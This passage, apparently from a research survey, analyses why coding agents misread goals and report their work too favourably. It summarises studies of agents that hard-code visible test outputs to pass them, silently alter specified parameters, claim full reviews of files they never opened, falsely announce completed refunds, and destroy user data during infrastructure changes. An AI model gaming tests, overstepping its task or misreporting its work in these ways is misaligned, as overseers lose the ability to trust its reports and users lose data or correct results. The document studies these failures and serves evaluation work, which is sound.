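It is doubtful that models will stop and say so. The models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts, although they had access to everything they needed. They declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. In the attempts that included a critic, they never recognised an impossible task. Those are older models, but a critic with the same habit would approve a plan based on a guess instead of pointing out that the request leaves something open.

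## Misread goals and errors in the request

When an agent carries out a sensible plan exactly and still delivers the wrong thing, either it misread the goal or the request contained an error. The distinction matters because a better reading of the request would have prevented only the first problem.

### A test for telling them apart

An agent has misread the goal if a careful reader of the request, with the same context, would have avoided the mistake. If that reader would have made it too, the error was in the request.

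The context includes the project's files, the earlier conversation and anything else the agent could have looked up. In the case of the developer who typed "200 memes on each" and meant 20, a careful reader might find 200 odd for a site with 47 memes, but the site may be about to grow, so the request is at fault. If a design note in the project specifies 20 memes per page, however, a careful reader would notice the conflict, and an agent that built pages of 200 without mentioning it has misread the goal. The test therefore classifies failures rather than requests, because a request can contain an error that the agent should have caught.

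A session in Tang and colleagues' study is closer to the borderline. A developer working on a presentation asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed landscape was the problem and forced the slides into 4:3. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape.

Taken literally, the developer had asked only for an explanation. But people often phrase complaints as questions, so it was reasonable to suspect that they wanted something changed. It was unclear whether they thought slide 2 was wrong because it was landscape, or the other slides were wrong because they weren't. On balance this is a misread goal, because a careful reader would have noticed that the question left the format open. Explaining the cause first would have been safe whichever format the developer wanted.

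That reasoning goes too far if it requires agents to notice and raise every ambiguity. Almost every request is ambiguous about something, so no request would ever be at fault. A careful, sensible reader raises only the ambiguities that would noticeably change the result and have no obvious default. People will disagree about where that line falls, so the test is clear for typos and ignored sentences but much less clear for requests of four or five words.

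### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues collected their 20,574 sessions from two sets of public logs. Developers had exported 14,789 of them with the SpecStory tool and committed them to GitHub. The other 5,785 came from developers who had opted in to logging of their command-line agents. GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. Every record had to quote the conversation, and an episode counted only if the developer visibly objected to or corrected what the agent did.

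The same model then checked the records again and discarded those whose quotations did not support the claim, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. In over a third of the discarded records, the claim was that an agent had not done something it may have done outside the visible chat. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine.

GPT-5.4 then labelled what went wrong in each episode and why. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for what went wrong and 72% of the time for the cause. The two experts had agreed with each other on the cause in only 65% of cases, so the figures for causes are rough.

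About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column is an inference from how plan checks work, and the study did not test any of these checks.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Could a check against the plan see it? |
|---|---:|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | If the plan includes the constraint |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | No, because the plan contains the misreading |
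| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | If the checker examines the work itself |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Usually, if the plan describes what the code should do |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Only if the planned fix visibly fails |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Only if the extra work is not in the plan |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | Yes |

Faulty code and malformed commands, the clearest execution slips, account for at most 20.7% of episodes. The true share is probably higher, because developers often fix small coding errors themselves without complaining.

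Broken constraints are harder to classify. In some sessions, developers told the agent to mark tasks as done only after they had approved them, but it marked them without approval. Breaking that rule is a slip that a check can find if the plan includes the rule, but the check passes if the agent left it out.

One of the worst episodes has this label, although the developer may never have stated the constraint in advance. The developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud infrastructure replaced the pool of user accounts, which destroyed existing users' data, and its next changes would have deleted the pool again. A careful reader knows without being told that a new login method shouldn't delete the users, so by the test this is a misread goal, not an incomplete request. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in only 11 of the 16,118 episodes.

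An underspecified instruction lay behind 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, or about 12% of all episodes. GPT-5.4 chose this label when the request left meaningful room for interpretation and the agent filled the gap wrongly. It did not have to decide whether a careful reader would have filled the gap correctly, so the figure doesn't measure how often the request was at fault. A careful reader might or might not have correctly interpreted many of these requests, including "could we paginate?"

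Only 9.33% of the episodes (1,504) show a resolution in the log. Of these, 91.49% needed the developer's correction, the developer took over the work in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The 91.49% figure is largely a result of how the episodes were selected, because mistakes that an agent caught before the developer objected never entered the data. It is therefore not strong evidence that agents can't find their own misreadings.

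Comparing types of failure within the data is more informative. The paper reports that agents corrected about 20% of malformed commands themselves. This must be a share of the resolved cases, because 20% of all cases would be about 94 self-corrections, and the whole study has only 45. Error messages probably prompted most of these corrections, as in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, but a misread request produces no error message.

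Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of them, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share. The cause is unclear because models and working habits both changed over that period. Still, the failures that a plan check handles best seem to be becoming less common.

### Reading a requirement correctly and then dropping it

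Agents sometimes read a requirement correctly at first and misread it later. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement, then find a reason to settle for one that doesn't.

Their main example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The task was to keep the fields that convert successfully when others fail. A method called "refine" should then fix the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. But then a failed field that the new data didn't cover would lose its original error message. To keep that message, which nobody had asked for, the agent decided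 to merge all the new data with the original input. This allows new data to overwrite fields that had already converted. In its reasoning, the agent called the choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its code failed two of the 69 tests.

This is clearly a misread goal, since the agent had read the request correctly a moment earlier. The code would still pass a check against the plan, because the plan was to merge everything.

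Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. The agent decides that the requirement can mean something else, that some of the situations it covers won't arise, that a weaker version is good enough, or that it conflicts with another requirement. When they asked agents about such choices on 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 of them in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105 tasks. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided.

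Rereading the request did very little to prevent this. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 43.4% of the tasks in its first run and 44.2%, one more task, when it had to review its plan for mistakes with the task description repeated. When the model had to list every requirement and check its output against each one, it averaged 44.25% over four runs, the same as without the check. The agent still believes its reason for a choice when it rereads the request, so it accepts the same choice again.

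Before the agent writes any code, it receives a message that falsely appears to come from the people who wrote the task. The message asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, so the agent can answer without admitting a mistake. A second message reveals the deception and asks the agent to check each reported choice against the task. Together, the messages raised the average score from 44.25% to 50.22%. A single run without the deception scored 43.4%, but scores varied by about three points between runs, so it's uncertain how much the deception itself contributed.

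### When the request is complete

Agents misread goals much less often when someone has written the request carefully. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write plans for tasks in 22 fields and used a language model to mark the errors. They found goal-understanding errors, where a plan misinterprets what the user wants, in 0.3% of GPT-5's complete plans and 7.8% of those by the weakest model, InternVL3.5-30B. When models chose the next few actions partway through a task, the rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.0%. Complete plans violated explicit constraints far more often, at rates of 16% to 50%.

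These are shares of all plans, whereas the 26.95% in the coding sessions is a share of failures. GPT-5 got about a quarter of its plans wrong, so misread goals appear in only about 1% of its wrong plans, still far below 26.95%. The difference more likely comes from the requests. Benchmark tasks need a checkable answer, so their builders remove the vagueness that is normal when a developer talks to an agent.

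The benchmark also includes 400 requests that nobody could satisfy. The models refused 60% to 80% of those with contradictory constraints, but only 6% to 65% of those that left out necessary information. GPT-5 refused 80% of the contradictory requests and 40% of the incomplete ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%. As with the missing steps in robot plans, the models caught omissions less often than errors.

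These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same difficulty with larger specifications. *SLR-Eval* (2026) gave 23 agents the first drafts of 58 design proposals from projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. The agents had to find the problems that the projects' own experts later raised. Omissions made up 58% of those problems. On average, the agents found 22.8% of the omissions, a smaller share than for any other type of problem. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 overall, where 1 means a full match with the experts. The agents got no credit for valid criticisms that the experts hadn't made, so these scores may be somewhat low.

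One Kubernetes proposal had such a flaw in its plan for preventing programs from blocking each other. Suppose two programs each need four graphics processors (GPUs), and only four are available. If each program takes two and waits for the rest, neither ever runs. The proposal would have started each program only when all of its parts could run, but it still assigned the GPUs one at a time and held them in the meantime, so the two programs could still block each other. An agent that implemented the draft exactly would have left this problem unsolved.

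It's debatable whether a careful reader would have noticed the contradiction between the purpose and the mechanism. Both were in the proposal, but an average of 15 reviewers discussed each of these proposals, and it would be harsh to call an agent careless for missing what took a group of specialists to work out.

### Three mistakes in a specification

*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026) describes what two agents did when a written specification contained errors. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex received the same instructions for a simple analysis. They had to add 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to simulated noise from the Einstein Telescope, a planned detector, and see how many a search could recover. The search compares the data with a bank of template signals and counts a detection when the signal-to-noise ratio is above 8.

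Both agents encountered three mistakes:

- The instructions used a command option that the installed program did not accept.
- They gave the signal files as numbers 1 to 100, but the files were numbered 0 to 99.
- A file describing the noise could contain only numbers, but its first version began with a line of text.

Inguglia counts all three as errors in the specification, although the third could equally be a mistake by the agents. Codex reported each problem, patched its program and restarted the affected stage. Claude Code fixed all three without mentioning them. Both then recovered all 100 signals. Codex took about 16 minutes and Claude Code took 3.4, and the restarts caused most of the difference.

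The specification seems to have contained a fourth problem. Its success criteria required fewer than 1,000 templates, but both agents produced about 3,400. Inguglia explains that this follows from the 5 Hz low-frequency limit, which the specification also required. A check against the success criteria would detect a failure, but it couldn't show whether the mistake was in the agent's work, the limit of 1,000 or the 5 Hz setting.

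For a second run, Inguglia asked for weaker signals with ratios between 7 and 50. Codex used that range and missed one signal, whose ratio came out at 7.97, just below the detection threshold of 8. Claude Code raised the lower end of the range to 8 without saying so and recovered all 100. Neither agent asked what to do about signals below the threshold.

Inguglia treats the instruction as ambiguous and does not count the difference as an error by either agent, but also argues that Claude Code pursued a clean result instead of the one specified. The careful-reader test supports the second view. "7 to 50" is precise, and the success criteria required detecting only 80% of signals, so some could be missed. If a reader suspected that 7 was a mistake for 8, that would be a reason to mention it.

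This simple analysis, run twice, shows that two competent agents can respond to the same mistakes in different ways and get nearly identical results. Because it is only one analysis, and Inguglia reconstructed the agents' behavior from logs and the agents' own reports, it can't show that one product generally reports more than the other.

### Following, silently correcting and reporting

The differences show up later. Suppose the agent building the meme site suspects that the developer's "200" should be 20.

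If the agent follows the request as written, the developer gets a single page with all 47 memes. This isn't what the developer wanted, but it matches the instruction, so the developer can quickly trace the problem to the typo. Following a mistaken request does more harm when the result looks right or when nobody can undo the action.

If the agent silently uses 20 and has guessed correctly, the developer gets the right pages immediately. But the written request still has 200 in it, so the next agent to work from it may build pages of 200, and a test based on it will reject the correct pages. If the agent has guessed wrong, the developer finds pages of the wrong size and has no record of why. The second gravitational-wave run is worse, because the change made the result look better. Someone who saw the instruction "7 to 50" next to a perfect detection rate would conclude that the search can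 find signals below its threshold.

If the agent reports the problem, the developer can correct the number or confirm it. The agent doesn't have to stop working to do this. It can build pages of 20 and put the change at the top of its summary, which takes a few seconds of the developer's time. However, a report only helps if somebody reads it. No one was supervising the two agents in Inguglia's experiment, so Codex's reports could only be useful afterwards.

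A plan check passes all three responses, because the plan contains whichever number the agent decided to use.

### When tests stand in for the request

A request often comes with tests, and an agent may treat passing them as the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification. Its 30 programming tasks range from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests use several features together. For a database, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

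gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests add no new requirements, and the specification states that people will use the features in combination. A gap therefore shows that the agent passed the tests that came with the specification without meeting the specification itself, not that the specification is wrong.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. One database passed 100% of them but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces couldn't share information. The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run,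 Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it ranked versions by their visible score. A plan check with the completion criterion "all visible tests pass" would also have ranked the table higher.

The largest gaps tended to occur in the largest programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

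Zhao and colleagues overstate the case when they call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent optimises the measure at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. An honest agent of limited ability would also show a gap, because making features work together is harder than making each one work alone. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. When they added visible tests that combined features, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. If agents had simply been ignoring whatever the visible tests left out, better tests should have narrowed it on both tasks.

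### What a proof leaves open

Tests cover a limited number of cases, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a formal specification with a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier then checks a proof of this statement:

for every input that meets the precondition, the program's output meets the postcondition

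A formal verifier checks whether code meets its specification, so it can't detect that the specification misstates the user's goal. For example, suppose the postcondition for a meme site requires the number of pages to be rounded down. If seven memes are left over after the last full page, the verifier will correctly prove that the code meets the postcondition, even though the site never shows those seven memes.

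A specification can also be true to the goal but too weak. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal specification for fixing a real bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library that was cutting off parts of some histograms. The specification requires a frame that contains every point of the plot, with at least one point touching each side. Without the second requirement, a frame a million times too large would provably meet the specification.

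Such weak specifications do pass verification. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a set of short exercises, but only 1.9% came with a proof tied to a separately defined specification. The 1.9% figure overstates the problem, because a proof can establish something useful without referring to a separate definition. But for some programs, the verifier assumed that the expected results were right and proved little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

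A model that writes the specification after seeing the code may also copy the code's mistakes. An agent that rewrites its plan afterwards to match its work has the same problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification, and 903 of the 1,403 programs were wrong. Some of these passed anyway, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because it described the program's faulty behavior instead of the required behavior. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this.

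Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what a person meant in ordinary language. A proof relates two formal objects, and a person's intention isn't a formal object. Someone could write the intention down as a second formal statement and prove that it agrees with the first, but they would still need to know whether the second statement is right.

Proof still helps a lot when the specification is good. On 500 real software problems, about a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The others usually covered only part of the required behavior. The correct specifications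 came from a process that could consult the known fix and the hidden tests, which aren't available for new work.

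## Checks that rely on the agent's own account

A checker needs both a correct specification to compare the work with and evidence of what the agent did. The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own report.

Suppose the agent building the meme site planned to round up but rounds down, then reports that all three page links work. A checker that relies on this report will miss the execution slip, which it could have caught by opening the page.

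In the earlier count of 1,000 runs, the plan check caught 90 of the 100 slips, and 12.6% of the accepted work was wrong. If the agent's reports did not show half of those 90 slips, a check that relied on the reports would catch only 45, and the share of accepted work that was wrong would rise to 16.9%.

A checker can do better by reading the record of the run or examining the finished work. Which is enough depends on what the agent has claimed.

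### Steps that the agent reports but never took

Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work made up more than a fifth of the failures that developers objected to in real coding sessions, but that figure leaves out errors nobody noticed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and compared their claims with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. A missing test alone did not count against a claim.

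They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. Errors that show up when someone uses the result are probably overrepresented, because a user had to notice each one.

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had run the tests and pushed the changes, so a checker reading the record would have found a successful push. The checker would have had to look at the pull request to see that the changes had not arrived.

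Skipped steps are easier to detect. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files and report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a sprint plan based on a software team's backlog. Each collection fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested.

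A program then searched the record for lines that appear in only one file and counted a file as opened if at least one of those lines had reached the agent. This standard is lenient, since an agent could get credit for a long file after reading one line. When the agent had left files unopened, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) decided whether it had falsely claimed a full review, failed to mention the gap, or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes misleading.

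| Model | Runs | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
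| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82% |
| All | 1,140 | 774 | 409 | 213 | 80% |

Gemini has fewer runs because it refused the three code reviews. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all "in full". In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" for the release check, but it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 did report accurately in one proof review, giving the number of proofs it had read line by line and calling 113 unread ones the main gap in its findings.

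If the plan was to read every file and then write the brief, a check against these reports would usually find the first step complete. Counting the opened files would show that it wasn't, without anyone having to judge the quality of the review.

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each collection, and agents that left files unread missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. When all the evidence for a defect had reached an agent, the agent reported the defect 83% of the time. Otherwise, it did so 2% of the time.

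In another experiment on six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to other agents. Delegation raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 81% to 94%, which the paper presents as a failure to improve honesty. But it also cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reviews therefore fell from 276 to 183, so someone relying on these reviews would be better off with delegation.

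These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small repositories, each with a tempting shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most of the 14 combinations of model and software never reported the job done after taking the shortcut. False reports seem to be much more common when the honest work is long and repetitive.

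### Judges that read the whole run

A judge that reads the whole run should be able to catch claims that the record contradicts. Advani (2026) tested this on false success claims in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

The main data were 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program checks the final state of the database to determine whether each run succeeded. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with the agent falsely claiming success, or about 6% of all runs. The share of failed runs with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked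 instead of checks on whether it had.

The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act and check the results, which may have exposed failures before the agent could claim success. But the telecom result comes from a single setting with 15 false claims, and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

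A second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents manage someone's email, payments and music. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret what they wrote. In the 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a verdict, it recorded "success" 76% of the time. This figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

Advani then had five models judge a sample of the tau2-bench runs, using five different prompts. Advani reports the results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help.

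Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Three of them rated failed runs as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the run ended with a claim of completion rather than an admission of failure. Some difference is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence that a run failed, but the judges also barely distinguished false claims from true ones. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest when Advani removed the agent's final message, which raised its score from 0.58 to 0.64.

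Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, scoring at most 0.54, but that result is hard to interpret. The agent had failed the task in every run, falsely claiming success in half of them and honestly reporting failure in the other half. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would answer no every time and score about 0.5.

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and two-word phrases in the agent's closing message, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. The most useful words and phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". On tasks it had not seen in training, the program scored 0.83. If people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge.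 Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms.

The program does not check whether a refund exists. Advani's labelling of the runs probably helped its score, too. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message matched a list of phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", whereas a real success could end in any words. The program could therefore score well partly by recognising the phrases that defined the label. To address this, Advani trained a version without the closing message. It scored almost as well, but that test seems to have used the same tasks for training and testing. The program also transferred poorly between the airline and the shop, scoring about 0.67 when trained on one and tested on the other. It needs little computation to choose runs for closer inspection, but Advani recommends comparing the record with the actual state of the world when mistakes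 have serious consequences.

Judges can do much better than these five did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a work report and the preceding record, and had it check each claim separately, with guidance on the common types of error. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its complaints were correct. When the researchers only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its complaints were correct. The same team wrote the guidance and the labels, which may inflate the first result. But the model did fairly well even with the plain request, so Advani's results partly reflect older models and a vaguer question. A judge can answer "Did the agent complete the task?" from an overall impression, but to check whether a particular command ran, it has to look for that command in the record.

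One report that Yang and colleagues examined described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The guided judge caught the mismatch, but the plain request did not reveal it.

### When the evidence is not in the record

Some claims concern effects that neither the agent nor a judge reading its work can see. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to get more people to sign up. The criterion was sound for that goal, and the experiment varied the evidence used to apply it.

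In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and rejected ones were undone. There were three evaluators:

- The agent's own verdict, which accepted any change that the agent had made and justified.
- A stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that slow a page down.
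- A measurement of sign-ups, which accepted a change only if sign-ups rose.

The sign-ups came from simulated users. A program calculated their chance of signing up from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear button, their size, the number of steps in the process and the length of the text. The program ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before each run that the agent couldn't reach it.

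The agent completed three runs of six cycles under each evaluator, for 54 cycles in all. It claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of them brought no increase in sign-ups. The table gives averages over the three runs. Sign-ups started at about 33.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of six | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Final sign-ups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's own verdict | 6.0 | 56% | 76.7 |
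| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 |

In one run where the agent judged its own changes, it reported six improvements in a row, but the last three lowered sign-ups. It first removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step, which together raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email field and a testimonial. These are all standard advice for such pages, but sign-ups fell with each one, to 91 by the end of the run.

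The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted still reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It could work out how large a page was, but not how page size affected these users. For example, it approved a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23.

On a second task, success could be judged from the work itself. The pages needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task. It accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected the polishing the agent kept doing after meeting them all. The error rate of the agent's own verdict stayed at 0.50, because nobody compared its claims with the requirements.

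This preliminary draft covers one agent model and three runs per evaluator, so the exact percentages mean little. The agent's own verdict is also an unusually weak baseline, since the agent in effect accepted all its changes. An agent that had to look for faults before deciding might have rejected some. Measured sign-ups got a perfect score by design, because that evaluator could accept only changes that raised the number. The informative results are that the stronger model made errors on the first task and none on the second.

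The size of those errors depends on how the researchers designed their simulated users. If testimonials had encouraged sign-ups in the simulation, the agent and the model judge would have looked more accurate. Park and Choi reply that companies run real experiments on websites because these often show that plausible ideas have no effect or do harm.

Measuring the outcome can also mislead. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose, which counted as an improvement. The model judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and many site owners would agree. The sign-up count was accurate, but it didn't measure whether the accounts were verified.

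### Confidence before and after the work

If an agent could tell when its work is doubtful, people could inspect only the uncertain results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro. One instance of a model wrote a fix, and another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success. The second instance made its estimate either before the work, when it had seen only the problem and the existing code, or afterward, when it could also see the finished fix. In a third version, it was instructed to search the finished fix for bugs before estimating.

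The first four columns of numbers are percentages, and the last three are AUROC, which here is the chance that a successful fix got a higher estimate than a failed one.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
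| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every estimate was far too high on average. After the work, Gemini predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. The estimates were also little help in predicting which fixes would work, which is a worse problem for someone deciding what to inspect. If an agent is always 40 points too optimistic, subtracting 40 corrects its estimates, but that doesn't help when good and bad fixes get the same score.

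All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in an ordinary review of the finished fix. The differences are too small to be statistically significant with 100 problems, so it's safer to conclude that seeing the fix didn't clearly help. In one example that suggests why, the estimating agent gave a change to a web browser a 45% chance of success beforehand, because the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without outside documentation. After seeing a plausible fix that in fact failed, it raised its estimate to 82% and remarked that the "logic seems sound".

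Asking the models to look for bugs brought their estimates closest to the actual success rates for all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that in fact failed. A reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the request lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so it didn't make the model any better at telling them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad fixes, although these differences could be due to chance.

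Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Kaddour and colleagues showed the estimating agent a run when it was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success dropped from 58% to 17%, and it dropped slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed.

Newer models solve many more of these problems, which would narrow the gap between estimated and actual success even if their judgement hadn't improved. An agent that always predicts 80% and succeeds 80% of the time looks well calibrated, but nobody can use its estimates to work out which fifth of its work to inspect.

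### Why the accounts are too favourable

None of these results depends on the agent intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by comparing the report with the record, so the term covers an agent that has lost track of what it read as well as one that knows its report is wrong.

Missing evidence explains many of the errors. The sign-up agent could not see the simulated users, and the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could read the code but not run it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a case of false evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site, and the researchers had the network return a forged success message. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. The message gave it some reason to believe the return had gone through, but viewing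 one more page would have shown that it hadn't.

This explanation doesn't work for the file reviews. The agent had its own record of which files it had opened but didn't consult it, so better access to information would not have helped.

Agents may also be lenient towards their own work, which is why Anthropic gave its harness a separate evaluator. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appears to be their own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. But leniency doesn't fully explain the errors. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both gave GPT's fixes higher estimates than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets. Park and Choi's judge made errors in both directions, and a judge that was only lenient would not have rejected so many real improvements.

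Plausible wording or code can mislead any reader, including the model that produced it. In the proof reviews, Smyth and colleagues noticed that some agents that approved a faulty proof restated the bad step in its correct, textbook form, without mentioning the change, and then certified that every step was justified. These agents seem to have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. A judge that reads only the agent's restatement will miss the error.

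Training may be one cause of these false reports. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training will reward both. Admitting that work is unfinished may even score worse than falsely claiming it is done. Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible and note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its o3 model, but they did not test it.

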